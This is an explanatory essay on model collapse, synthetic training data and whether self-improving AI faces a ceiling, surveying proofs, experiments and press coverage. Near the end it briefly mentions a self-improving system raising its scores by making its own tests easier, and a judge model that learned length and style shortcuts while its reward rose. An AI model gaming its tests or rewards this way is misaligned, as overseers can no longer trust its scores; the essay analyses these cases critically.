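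The researchers also trained GeoDiff, a diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules, on 40,000 examples over eight generations. Its error stayed roughly constant under accumulation. Under replacement, the error jumped in the first generation trained on synthetic data and then changed little.

The results for faces were less favourable. Variational autoencoders trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, ended up producing a single kind of face when each model's outputs replaced the earlier data. Accumulating the data slowed the decline but didn't stop it within the experiment. The generated faces still varied in major respects, such as gender, but they almost never had glasses or other accessories. The model could still represent these features, since it reconstructed glasses and hats when given a photograph that contained them. Its unprompted output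 had lost tails of the data even though the original photographs remained in the training set.

Accumulation also requires developers to train on an ever-larger pool of data. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of using data, including one in which the pool grows but each generation trains on a fixed-size subset of it. In this case, the test loss worsened slowly. A developer with a fixed computing budget may therefore do worse than the π²/6 result suggests.

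### When more data stop helping

A model whose error stays bounded may still fail to improve as its developers expected. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied how training on generated data affects scaling laws, which are formulas for how error falls as the amount of data, model size or computing power grows.

Their simplest model is a lookup table. The world consists of items, which might be facts or skills, and the item of rank *i* turns up with a probability proportional to $i^{-β}$. The table gives the right answer for any item it has seen and fails on the rest. With *T* real examples, its error falls roughly as

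$$E \approx T^{-(1 - 1/β)}$$

If β is 3/2, eight times as much data halves the error.

Now suppose the training data come from a generator that never produces items beyond rank *k*, perhaps because of a top-p setting. The error becomes

$$E \approx T^{-(1-1/β)} + k^{-(β-1)}$$

and the second term does not depend on *T*. If β is 3/2 and *k* is 1,000, the missing items make up about 2.4 per cent of real cases, so the error cannot fall below 2.4 per cent. Extra generated examples stop helping much at around $k^β$, or 32,000.

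Even without such a setting, a generator trained on $T_0$ examples will have missed most items ranked beyond about $T_0^{1/β}$. However much text a developer samples from it, the error stays above a minimum that depends on $T_0$. Under replacement, this minimum grows in proportion to the number of generations, as the error did in the regression model.

Some real data change the outcome. If a share π of the examples is real, the error stops falling for a while, but once *T* passes roughly $k^β/π$ it starts to fall again:

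$$E \approx (πT)^{-(1-1/β)}$$

With 2 per cent real data and the numbers above, this happens at around 1.6 million examples. Since π*T* is the number of real examples, the model then does about as well as if it had trained on those alone, so the synthetic data neither help nor do lasting harm. They can help earlier, when real examples are scarce, by covering common items that the real sample missed.

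It also matters which real data a developer adds. Examples from the missing tail restore the scaling law only if they start almost exactly where the generator's output stops. If they start at twice the cutoff rank, neither source covers the items in between, so the error floor remains.

This recovery depends on every item having one right answer and on the generated data containing no wrong answers. Ordinary text can continue in many ways, and a model trained on a mixture of human and generated text learns the probabilities of that mixture. If these differ from the probabilities in human text, training on more of the same mixture won't close the gap.

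Dohmatob and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 2 on about 2.2 million Wikipedia passages. In each generation, the model read the first 96 tokens of each original passage and wrote the next 32, with temperature and top-p both set to 0.9. The next model trained on these continuations. Additional data helped less after one generation and much less after two. Mixing in a random 2 per cent of the original data greatly reduced the damage. However, as in the OPT-125m experiment, the prompts also supplied human information.

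### How much harm a small synthetic share can do

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*. They proved that even a small, fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. According to their abstract, one synthetic example in 1,000 can be enough. The 2024 preprint put the figure at 1 per cent.

The proof again uses linear regression, but with two sources of labels. Real labels follow the true weights, $w_1$, and synthetic ones follow slightly different weights, $w_2$. The size of the mismatch is c². If a share $p_2$ of the data is synthetic, a model with plenty of data settles on the weighted average of the two, which is off by $p_2$ times the difference. Squaring this gives the second term in

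$$E \approx \frac{σ^2 d}{n} + p_2^2 c^2$$

where *n* is the total number of examples. More data shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged.

The second term is tiny when the synthetic share is. If the mismatch c² equals the noise variance σ², the two terms are equal at these dataset sizes:

| Synthetic share | Error that remains, as a multiple of c² | Examples per feature at which the two terms are equal |
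|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 4 |

In this model, any fixed share of synthetic data eventually stops progress, but at one in 1,000 a developer would need a million examples per feature before the remaining error mattered as much as ordinary sampling error. One in 1,000 is therefore not a danger threshold. Collapse here means that extra data stops improving the model, so a model can collapse in this sense and still be very accurate.

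The evidence from language models is weaker than the theorem. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on children's stories, had it write synthetic versions, and trained new models on mixtures with synthetic shares from 0.1 to 100 per cent. With even moderate amounts of synthetic text, the new models improved more slowly as the number of training tokens grew. The researchers predict from the theory that improvement will eventually plateau or become much slower, but they did not observe this in the experiment.

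Among the models trained only on synthetic stories, the larger ones did better below about 10 billion tokens but worse above 30 billion. The researchers' theory predicts such a reversal around the interpolation threshold, the point at which a model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly. According to the theory, larger models reduce the damage when the dataset is smaller than this threshold and increase it when the dataset is larger.

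The regression result depends on the mismatch staying the same as the dataset grows. That would be a reasonable assumption for a company that keeps buying text from one flawed generator, but not for a series of models that each learn from more real data than the last, because their outputs should come closer to the real distribution over time.

Dohmatob and colleagues analysed a method in which each new model relabels the synthetic examples. With a fixed share of real data, the method restored the normal scaling law, but it required developers to know which examples were real and to find new real data at least as fast as synthetic data accumulated. In their tests, it still did worse than training on the real data alone.

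### Where accumulation works and where it fails

*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) extends the accumulation result from predicted labels to many kinds of generative models. It studies maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the parameters that give the training data the highest probability. Language models are trained towards the same goal, by minimising their loss. As in the regression proof, each generation adds *n* new samples to the pool, and no new real data are added.

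Under certain conditions, they proved that with high probability the parameters after *T* generations differ from the true ones by at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(4d/δ)}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of parameters, δ is the allowed chance of failure and *C* is a constant. The number of generations does not appear. It enters only through the required sample size, which must grow with a power of the logarithm of *T*. A series could therefore run for a very long time with a modest *n*, even as the real share fell towards zero. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on appears in this proof as well, for the same reason.

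The conditions are that the model's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters and that the data can distinguish nearby parameter settings. Barzilai and Shamir then constructed models that break the smoothness condition and collapse even when data accumulate.

In one construction, the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model family can also place a little probability between 2 and 3, and a parameter α controls both how much it places there and where the main block of probability ends. The largest of *n* sampled points usually falls short of 1, so the best fit sets α slightly above zero, at about 1/(2*n*). The first model still fits the real data closely, but when it generates *n* samples, there is about a one-in-five chance that at least one falls between 2 and 3.

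The model family also includes a very narrow spike that can be placed anywhere in that region and gets narrower as α grows. A narrow spike over a stray point gives that point a very high probability density. The second model can therefore reach a higher likelihood with a large α and the spike on the stray point, even though this fits the rest of the data worse. Its distribution is then far from the real one, although all the real data are still in the training set. In a second construction, one family of models eventually collapses at every sample size *n*, and the number of generations before collapse can grow arbitrarily slowly with *n*.

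Barzilai and Shamir acknowledge that these models are artificial, and they doubt that a similar failure could occur without such abrupt changes. They argue that neural networks satisfy the conditions at least approximately. This is plausible for smoothness, but less so for the condition that every change in the parameters has a measurable effect, because large networks usually have many parameters that can change together with almost no effect on the output. The theorem also assumes that each model samples from its full distribution, so it does not cover sampling with top-p or low temperatures.

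### When new real data keep arriving

People continue to write, and Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, worked out what this changes. In their model, each round adds fresh real samples and samples from the latest model to a pool that keeps everything. Let α now be the real share of each round's new data, and let *p* describe how fast the model learns from clean data, with error falling as the number of samples to the power −*p*. They proved that after *t* rounds the distance from the real distribution is at most of the order of

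$$t^{-\min(p,\,α)}$$

with an extra logarithmic factor when *p* and α are equal. The models therefore converge to the real distribution however small the real share is, as long as it stays above zero.

The real share limits the speed because each model learns partly from the mistakes of earlier ones. Suppose the error falls as $t^{-r}$. Its average over all earlier rounds is about $t^{-r}/(1-r)$, which is larger than the current error because the early models were worse. Synthetic data make up 1 − α of the pool, so they contribute an error of about

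$$\frac{1-α}{1-r}\,t^{-r}$$

The next model can keep the same rate only if the fraction is at most 1, which means *r* cannot exceed α.

Many statistical estimates have a *p* of 1/2. For these, halving the error bound takes four times as many rounds when more than half of the new data are real. With a real share of 25 per cent it takes 16 times as many, and with 10 per cent, 1,024 times as many. These figures come from an upper bound, so actual models could improve faster. A very small real share could make the guarantee useless in practice, even though the error would eventually reach zero.

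This result differs from the strong-collapse theorem, in which any fixed synthetic share stops progress, because the two assume different generators. Wang and colleagues have the latest model produce the synthetic data, and that model improves as real data arrive, so the mismatch between synthetic and real data shrinks, which it does not do in the strong-collapse theorem. Neither result shows that adding synthetic data is better than training on clean data alone. A developer who could identify the real samples and train only on them would get the full rate *p* at any α.

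The theorem also requires a learning method that works equally well on the real distribution and on any mixture of it with earlier models' outputs. The series converges to whatever the real samples represent, so if those samples always over-represent some group, the final model will too. Wang and colleagues show, however, that later models can recover if the sampling bias fades over time.

Even without a growing pool, very little new data can stop an unlimited drift. Take the task of estimating the mean of a bell curve whose variance, σ², is known. Each round uses *M* points, of which a share π is new and real and the rest come from the previous estimate. The expected squared error then settles at

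$$\frac{σ^2}{M} \cdot \frac{1}{1 - (1-π)^2}$$

With 1,000 points per round and no real ones, the expected squared error grows without limit. Including one real point in each round caps it at about half the variance. That is still a poor estimate, but using only that round's real point would give an error equal to the full variance. With 100 real points per round, the cap is about 0.5 per cent of the variance, compared with 1 per cent for the 100 points alone.

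### What this means for the open web

The original worry was that AI-written pages would gradually ruin the web as training data. Dohmatob and colleagues suggested in 2024 that, after many generations, these pages could make it impossible to learn from the web. That prediction follows from their formula for replacement, in which the error grows with every generation. The web is closer to accumulation, because old pages remain available and people add new ones.

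The share of text written by AI depends heavily on which text is counted. *A Tale of Tails* cites an estimate by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company's systems generated about 100 billion words a day, against 100 trillion from all people. That is 0.1 per cent of the human total, but most of what people say and most of what chatbots write never becomes a web page. For web pages, the best guide is Visokay and colleagues' estimate of about 24 per cent for Common Crawl.

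The theorem by Wang and colleagues uses the real share of newly added data, which must be lower than the overall 76 per cent if the AI share of all pages is still rising. Suppose an archive grows by a fifth in a year while its AI share rises from 16 to 24 per cent. About 64 per cent of the new pages would then have to contain AI text, which leaves a real share of 36 per cent. For a model with a *p* of 1/2, halving the bound would take about seven times as many rounds. With a real share of 76 per cent, it would take four times as many, the same as without contamination.

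That would be a slowdown rather than a collapse, and the calculation is rough. Human pages with light AI editing count towards the AI share but also supply new human information. The theorem assumes an unselected sample from one model, whereas AI-written web pages come from many models and people choose which to publish. But if many publishers relied on the same few models, with similarly narrow outputs, the mismatch might persist, and the strong-collapse result would be the better guide.

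The measured harm comes from controlled experiments in which researchers generated the synthetic text themselves, usually with one small model. Those experiments show that synthetic text can reduce the value of additional data and that discarding the original data makes the damage much worse. They do not measure how much the AI text already on the web has affected large models.

A direct test would clean crawls from different years in the same way, train the same model on an equal amount of text from each, and compare the results on the same human-written material. It would also need to score rare material separately. Even then, a worse result from newer crawls would not prove that AI text was responsible, since the subjects people write about and the sites that allow crawling also change.

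Developers can also fall back on older data, which the replacement proofs rule out. Visokay and colleagues found almost no AI text on pages from before 2022, so a developer who finds that newer pages make a model worse can train only on the older ones. The model would then miss recent events, slang and discoveries. AI-written pages could make it harder to learn about these from the web, but they cannot remove what earlier crawls contain.

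## The argument from collapse to a ceiling

Keeping the original data can stop a series of models from getting steadily worse, but it does not make later models better than those data would allow. In the house-price example, no later model had a lower expected error than the first. The ceiling claim could therefore be true even if collapse never happened. The usual argument for it has four premises and a conclusion:

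1. A generative model at best reproduces the distribution of its training data.
2. Its outputs therefore contain nothing that its training did not supply.
3. Each round of sampling from a model and training on the sample loses something.
4. An AI system that improves itself must rely more and more on such outputs.
5. Self-improvement therefore stalls or reverses.

The argument concludes that a self-improving system will stall or get worse, and these two outcomes need different support. The system stalls if a model's outputs add nothing and it has little else to learn from. For it to get worse, each round must also lose something, and the collapse experiments tested only that premise. If a developer prevents the loss by keeping old data, the system won't get worse, but it could still stall.

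The argument also has two unstated assumptions. One is that a model loses ability when its outputs move away from what people write. The other is that a system that stops learning from people has no other source of correction.

### What imitation rewards

The premise about reproducing a distribution has a simple mathematical basis. Suppose a model with distribution *Q* generates unlimited text, and a developer trains a successor, *R*, on all of it. The successor's expected loss is

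$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[-\log R(x)] = H(Q) + D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, R)$$

$H(Q)$ is the entropy of the older model's distribution, which the successor cannot change. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the successor's probabilities are from the older model's. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

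Suppose a model solves the programming exercise on one attempt in twenty, and the developer trains a successor on every attempt, right or wrong. If we record only whether each attempt succeeds, a successor that also succeeds 5 per cent of the time has an expected loss of 0.199, while one that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has a loss of 0.215. Training would push the better successor back towards 5 per cent, because the loss is lowest when its success rate matches the original model's.

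This calculation supports the claim that capability stalls, but not that it declines, since a perfect copy loses nothing. It also applies only to training on unfiltered outputs. In filtered self-training, the same equation implies that the successor moves towards the accepted attempts, all of which succeed.

### From a photocopier to the singularity

The idea reached the public before the first collapse papers appeared. On 9 February 2023, the *New Yorker* published *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. The essay begins with a German construction company's photocopier, which copied a floor plan of three rooms of different sizes but labelled them all as 14.13 square metres. Chiang compares language models to lossy compression, which saves space by discarding detail, and training on their text to repeatedly resaving a JPEG.

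Chiang then proposes judging a model's text by whether the company that made the model would train its next one on it. If ChatGPT's output was not good enough to train GPT-4, he suggests, it might not be good enough for human readers either. If a model wrote text good enough to train new models, that would be a reason to trust the text, but he suspects that producing such text would take "a major breakthrough".

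So Chiang offered a test without proving that no model could pass it. Some models have since passed it for some kinds of text. Olmo 3's developers, for instance, were willing to fine-tune a model on the outputs of two teacher models.

IBTimes UK's *Can AI Truly Self-Improve?* presented the *Nature* paper as evidence that language models cannot become more intelligent by training on their own content. Shumailov and colleagues did not test this. They measured how well later models predicted Wikipedia articles, and they used no verifier to select the better outputs.

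The article quotes Zakhar Shumaylov, a co-author of the paper, warning that without care over training data "things will always, provably, go wrong". But the proofs cover only replacement, and the article suggests that people could curate generated text before developers reuse it. In the same article, Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares the process to inbreeding within a species. The comparison captures the loss of variety but leaves out selection. Animal breeders sometimes mate close relatives on purpose to establish a trait they want, and accept the loss of variety.

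Researchers who spoke to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, drew narrower conclusions. Yarin Gal, another co-author of the *Nature* paper, said collapse was important to consider but not the imminent disaster some coverage had described. He said it does not threaten, for example, a cancer-detection system whose developers add synthetic images to its training data only once. He also pointed out that people already filter what they post by discarding chatbot answers that are false or make no sense.

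Sanmi Koyejo, a co-author of the work on accumulation, told the magazine that text from the web adds to human data instead of replacing it. Yunzhen Feng, who worked on *A Tale of Tails*, said that a developer who naively mixes real and synthetic data can still reach the same performance, but needs much more data and computing power. Pablo Villalobos of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, asked whether curated synthetic data could produce "the opposite of model collapse", with each model generating better data for the next. He was not sure that it could, but he saw some signs that it might.

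The stronger claim returned in 2026. Hector Zenil released a paper on the limits of self-training in January and revised it in February. On 29 April, the electronics site Hackaday presented his argument in *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning*. The article predicts that self-training will most likely end in model collapse instead of superintelligence, and concludes that developers must constantly supply "external, human-generated data".

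One reader objected in the comments that a model does not decay when nobody retrains it, and that developers who find a new version worse can delete it and restore the old one. This is a good reply to the claim that self-improvement must reverse, provided the developers have an external signal that the new version is worse.

### Zenil's external share

Zenil's version is stronger than an argument based on the *Nature* proofs because it allows for outside information at every round. Let $α_t$ be the external share at round *t*, *P* a fixed outside distribution and $Q_t$ the model's distribution. A simple model of the process is

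$$Q_{t+1} = α_t P + (1 - α_t) Q_t$$

Zenil argues that as the external share approaches zero, the outputs lose variety, which he calls entropy decay, and the model drifts with nothing external to correct it.

The loss of variety is easiest to calculate for the frequency table described earlier, in which each generation copies its probabilities from a sample of *N* items. Let *V* be the chance that two random draws from the table differ. When someone draws twice from the new table, there is a 1 in *N* chance of picking the same sampled item both times, in which case the draws must match. Otherwise they are two independent draws from the old table, which differ with probability *V*. The expected variety after one round is therefore

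$$\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) V_t$$

With 1,000 items per round, expected variety halves in about 693 rounds. The amount lost per round also shrinks as variety declines. For a large training set, the loss is too slow to matter unless biased sampling speeds it up.

A series can avoid collapse if the external share stays above some fixed minimum. That condition is stricter than it needs to be. If sampling error is small enough to ignore, the part of the original gap between the model and *P* that remains after *t* rounds is

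$$(1 - α_1)(1 - α_2)\cdots(1 - α_t)$$

Three schedules for the external share show what this means:

| External share at round *t* | Share at round 99 | Gap left after 99 rounds | Gap left in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 10% | 0.003% | none |
| 1/(*t* + 1) | 1% | 1% | none |
| 1/(*t* + 1)² | 0.01% | 50.5% | 50% |

The external share goes to zero in both of the two lower rows, but part of the gap remains permanently only in the last row. The outcome depends on the running total of the shares. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows without limit, so small corrections eventually remove the whole gap, but the sum 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on stays below 0.65, which is too little to remove all of it.

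The developer must also control sampling error, and can do so by increasing the number of outside examples at each round. For instance, under the 1/(*t* + 1) schedule with (*t* + 1)² examples per round, the training set at round 99 would contain 10,000 examples, 100 of them from outside. The outside share would keep falling while the model converged on *P*.

A falling share of outside data is therefore not enough to predict collapse. A company might collect more new measurements and human writing each year while its output of synthetic text grows even faster. The share of outside data would fall, but the total could still provide enough correction to prevent collapse.

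Even under the favourable schedules, the model converges only to the outside distribution *P*, so the argument implies a human ceiling only if *P* is human text. If *P* consists of correct answers to mathematics problems, the model converges to correct answers, which people do not always give.

### Moving away from people without getting worse

Suppose 80 per cent of people answer a question correctly, and the rest divide evenly among four wrong answers. One model reproduces these proportions exactly. Another is right 99 per cent of the time and gives each wrong answer 0.25 per cent of the time.

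| Measure | Model that matches people | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80% | 99% |
| Chance that two answers differ | 35% | 2% |
| Perplexity on people's answers | 2.18 | 3.34 |

The more accurate model is worse at predicting people. Its answers vary less, and the rare ones have almost disappeared. If it were a later generation in a series of models, these changes would count as collapse under several of the definitions that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, even though anyone who wanted the right answer would prefer this model.

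A system that matches people perfectly can still be more accurate than the average person. A developer could ask the first model the same question many times and take the most common answer, which would almost always be correct because most people in the example are right. On a question that most people get wrong, the same procedure would almost always give a wrong answer.

However, losing variety does not in itself improve accuracy. In the frequency-table model, an answer's chance of being the only one left equals its original probability. Over many questions like the one above, the series would end up always right on about 80 per cent and always wrong on the rest, so average accuracy would stay at 80 per cent.

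That average does not show a serious loss on hard problems. Suppose the model initially solves each exercise in a large set of programming exercises on one attempt in twenty. Twenty attempts at any one exercise then have a 64 per cent chance of including a correct program. By the end, the model always solves about 5 per cent of the exercises and never solves the others, so extra attempts do not help. The average success rate is still 5 per cent, but a verifier cannot select correct answers that the model no longer produces. Someone who plans to filter the outputs therefore has good reason to preserve rare answers, even when most of them are wrong.

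Some tasks depend on matching the human distribution. A model that predicts how a population will respond to a survey should reproduce minority views, and one that generates medical records should include rare illnesses. Koyejo told Communications of the ACM that synthetic data could erase less represented groups because models capture popular themes better than rare ones. His Stanford colleague Diyi Yang said that researchers had done very little work on the question, partly because developers of large models release few details of their training.

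The evidence from collapse is therefore directly relevant to tasks that involve representing people. Other tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing a program that meets a specification, have right answers that do not depend on what people think. On those tasks, a model whose output moves further from human text could be getting better or worse, so researchers have to check its answers as well as measure the distance.

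### Independence from people

Zenil counts simulators and verifiers as part of the external share, along with human writing. This makes his claim weaker than Hackaday's version, which calls for human-generated data. A commenter there pointed out that the Sun will look the same however much AI text people put online. A system with a telescope could keep learning about the Sun without reading any more human writing.

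The broader definition also makes the theorem harder to apply. In the mixture formula, the external share is a proportion of the training distribution, but a verifier filters examples without supplying any. If the external share counts only training examples, it is zero in filtered self-training, even though the tests determine which programs the model trains on. The theorem then describes a different process, because the formula has no term for selection. If the share also counts the tests, it is above zero and the system is not closed. In either case, the theorem does not show that a model cannot improve by training on programs that passed the tests.

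Zenil answers that strong accounts of self-improvement assume the external share vanishes. Some accounts do leave it out. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who has worked on self-improving systems for more than three decades, told Der Spiegel (2026), "The only limits are the speed of light and the available computing power." He doesn't mention the evidence needed to tell whether a change had improved the system. Zenil's objection is a good one against the idea that a model could become more intelligent simply by rereading and retraining on its own outputs.

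Most descriptions of self-improvement are less restrictive. According to Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop, in which models keep improving themselves and producing further models. "Closed" here means only that AI systems carry the process from one model to the next, so the loop can still receive information from outside. Der Spiegel describes the basic idea as a model that programs a more powerful copy of itself, which then programs another.

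Such a model could write a faster training program and time it, or try two network designs and measure which one better predicts human text that neither had seen. It could do all of this without training on its own prose or involving people, and the human text could be years old.

Zenil's point is stronger when the tests themselves have to change. The rules of Go always settle who won, so a program can play itself for as long as its developers like. A system that is supposed to become more capable at everything will soon need harder tests, including tests on some subjects that nobody has written yet. If it writes them itself, it may improve its scores by making the tests easier instead of becoming more capable. A self-improving system would therefore need an independent check on its tests as well as its answers. This is hard to satisfy, and Zenil has separate doubts about imperfect verifiers,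 but it is not a requirement for more human text.

AI lab leaders have mostly discussed self-improvement as engineering work and have not directly answered the collapse argument. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote in October 2025 that the field had not reached "self-improving AI" but was at the stage of "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". Clark's remark is about who does the work and doesn't address how much outside information the work uses, so it neither confirms nor refutes the ceiling claim.

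### Forecasts of stagnation and the record

Two kinds of forecast can be compared with what has happened since. One is that AI-written text would spoil training data. IBTimes UK reported that, as synthetic data builds up on the web, models might no longer improve with more data in the way that scaling laws predict. The other is that developers would run out of new human text. Researchers at Epoch AI expected this to happen between 2026 and 2032, according to Communications of the ACM, which added that progress could then stagnate.

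Progress has not stagnated so far. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single scale, rose from 130.0 in June 2024, the month before the *Nature* paper appeared, to 167 by September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Visokay and colleagues found that AI-written text took up a growing share of the web over the same period.

Other measures also rose. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Scientific American, this length was a few minutes for GPT-4 and about two hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. In May 2026, METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what its tasks can measure.

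Epoch AI also reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. These results are more direct evidence about the ceiling than a high exam score. If nobody had published a solution, the model could not have copied one from its training data, although it could have built one from methods people had written down.

This record counts against any forecast that models would soon stop improving, but it does not show that training on model outputs caused the improvement. The newer models also had new human data, much more computing power and more reinforcement learning, often with automatic checks. Nobody can tell from the rising scores how much each of these contributed, or whether synthetic text helped in one stage of training and hurt in another.

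These scores also don't rule out the losses that researchers found in the collapse experiments. Capability tests mostly reward correct answers, so a model could score higher while its writing became more uniform or its knowledge of rare subjects got worse. Feng's concern about cost is compatible with the record too. If contaminated data forced developers to spend twice as much on computing to reach a given score, scores would still rise as long as they kept spending.

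## Whether a model's own outputs can teach it anything new

The second premise of the ceiling argument is that a model's outputs contain nothing its training did not supply. The strongest mathematical support for this premise is the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that Zenil's argument also uses. The theorem is correct and covers every way of processing the outputs, not just the ones in the collapse experiments. But it measures information without accounting for the computation needed to extract it. A learner with limited computing power can gain from results that its data already imply but that it could not have worked out.

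### Why processing cannot add information

The theorem uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z)$$

$H(X)$ is the uncertainty about *X* in bits, and $H(X \mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty left for someone who knows *Z*. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of trick coin, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that lands tails 90 per cent of the time. If *X* is the kind of a coin drawn at random, $H(X)$ is one bit. Someone who sees the result of one toss, *Z*, can guess the kind correctly 90 per cent of the time. $H(X \mid Z)$ is then about 0.469 bits, so the toss gives 0.531 bits of information about the coin's kind.

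Now let *D* be a training dataset and *Z* the model trained on it. If training uses no other information about *X*, the three form a chain, X → D → Z, and the inequality is

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D)$$

We can prove this by counting the total information that the data and the model together give about *X* in two orders. If we count the data first, we get $I(X;D)$, and the model adds nothing, so the total is $I(X;D)$. If we count the model first, we get $I(X;Z)$, and the data cannot reduce it, so the same total is at least $I(X;Z)$. Therefore $I(X;Z)$ cannot exceed $I(X;D)$.

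Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a closed loop, in which model $Z_t$ generates a dataset and the next model learns only from that:

$$X \to Z_t \to D_t^{syn} \to Z_{t+1}, \qquad I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t)$$

In the coin example, suppose the first model guesses the coin's kind from one real toss and then simulates one toss of a coin of the guessed kind. A second model that guesses from the simulated toss is right 82 per cent of the time and has 0.320 bits of information about the real coin's kind. If the first model simulates 1,000 tosses instead, the second can almost always work out the first model's guess, and it is right 90 per cent of the time, which is the highest accuracy it can reach with any number of simulated tosses.

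The inequality therefore sets an upper limit but does not prove decline. The fall to 82 per cent came from the small sample, as in the collapse proofs, and disappeared with a larger one. Li and colleagues call collapse the predicted outcome of a closed loop, but that follows only if finite samples, limited capacity and approximation errors cause some loss at each round.

The theorem also requires *X* to be uncertain. The "true distribution" of human text is fixed, and a fixed quantity has no entropy, so its mutual information with anything is zero and the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0. To use the theorem, one has to treat the truth as unknown, like the coin drawn from the bag. This is natural for facts about the world but more awkward for mathematics, where the axioms already determine the answers to many questions.

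Mutual information is also not the same as ability. Always taking a model's most common answer raises accuracy when that answer is right, as with the question that 80 per cent of people answer correctly, and this requires no outside information. The inequality allows this because the model's probabilities already determine which answer is most common.

### What an outside signal can add

Li and colleagues extend the inequality to training with an external signal *S*, such as a test result:

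$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D) + I(X;S \mid D)$$

The last term is the information *S* carries about *X* beyond what the data contain. A second real toss of the coin would carry 0.531 bits by itself, but it adds only 0.211 bits after the first, because the two tosses give some of the same information.

In a loop, the current model takes the place of the data:

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S \mid Z_t)$$

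The value of a signal therefore depends on how much information it gives the particular model being trained. If a model passes a software test on one attempt in twenty, each result provides at most 0.29 bits of information on average. If it passes half the time, the limit is one bit, and if it always passes, the result adds nothing. A judge that changes along with the model can also stop providing outside information, as Li and colleagues found with a judge trained on its own verdicts.

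Random numbers cannot replace such a signal. If a lock has 10,000 possible codes, a list of 1,000 different random codes has a 10 per cent chance of including the right one, but it gives no information about which code is right until the codes are tried on the lock. Trying all 1,000 provides, on average, about 1.5 of the 13.3 bits needed to identify the code, mostly from the one case in ten in which the lock opens. Similarly, random sampling lets a model produce answers it would seldom give, but only selection can show which of them to learn from.

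Li and colleagues also argue that a coarse signal can be more efficient than a detailed one. Suppose 1,024 different programs would solve an exercise equally well. A model that learns to reproduce one reference solution has to learn which of the 1,024 its developers chose. That takes ten bits and doesn't make its programs any more correct, whereas a pass-or-fail test accepts any of the 1,024. As evidence, they cite JudgeRLVR, a judge trained on mathematics with only right-or-wrong verdicts. It also worked on code, logic and general reasoning, and did better than judges trained with domain-specific rewards.

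An informative signal makes improvement possible but does not guarantee it. In one of their own projects, Li and colleagues trained a judge using one family of models for all the correct solutions and another for all the incorrect ones. The first family wrote longer answers in a distinctive style. The judge learned to recognise length and style, so its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test set levelled off. Accuracy began to rise again after the researchers rebalanced the sources. They could not have predicted this from the inequality, and they acknowledge that their framework is mainly qualitative. It does not predict how many examples a method needs or how errors in the signal build up.

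### Answers that take work to find

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes, 83 and 97. In the sense defined by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, anyone who has the number already has the factors, because it determines them:

$$H(\text{factors} \mid 8051) = 0$$

A number determines its factors, so they carry no additional Shannon information, but a pupil who sees them worked out still learns something. For a suitably chosen 600-digit number, no known method would let an ordinary computer find the factors in a practical amount of time.

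Multiplying two large primes is much easier than factoring their product. A program can pick the primes at random, multiply them and write the product first, followed by the factors. It could make millions of solved problems this way, giving a model correct answers that it could not have found from the products alone. Training on them might not teach the model to factor new numbers, since there may be no fast method to learn.

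The example also complicates Li and colleagues' criterion. A program can check a proposed factorisation with one multiplication, and arithmetic alone determines the result. Someone with the rules of arithmetic and unlimited computing power would learn nothing from the check, and if they also had the axioms, they would learn nothing from a proof checker. Li and colleagues count proof checkers as external signals, which is sensible for real models, but a proof checker's verdict is then new only in the sense that the model could not reliably have worked it out.

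Researchers have made a similar objection using encrypted text. A reader with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, but for a real reader the plain version is much more useful for predicting, say, the text's topic. A blog post by lydianottingham describes this example and argues that such challenges to the inequality miss the point. Neither encryption nor factoring violates the theorem. These examples show only that mutual information is a poor measure of what a learner with limited computing power can gain.

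### Measuring what a limited learner can extract

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes this limit into account. Imagine compressing a dataset in two parts: a program *P* that predicts the data, and the extra bits needed to correct its predictions. The program must run within a time limit *T*. The best program, P*, makes the total as short as possible:

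$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\ \big\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)] \,\big\}$$

Here *X* is the whole dataset and |*P*| is the length of the program in bits. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, $S_T$, which measures the structure that a learner with that time limit can find. The second term's value for P* is the time-bounded entropy, $H_T$, which measures what still looks random to that learner.

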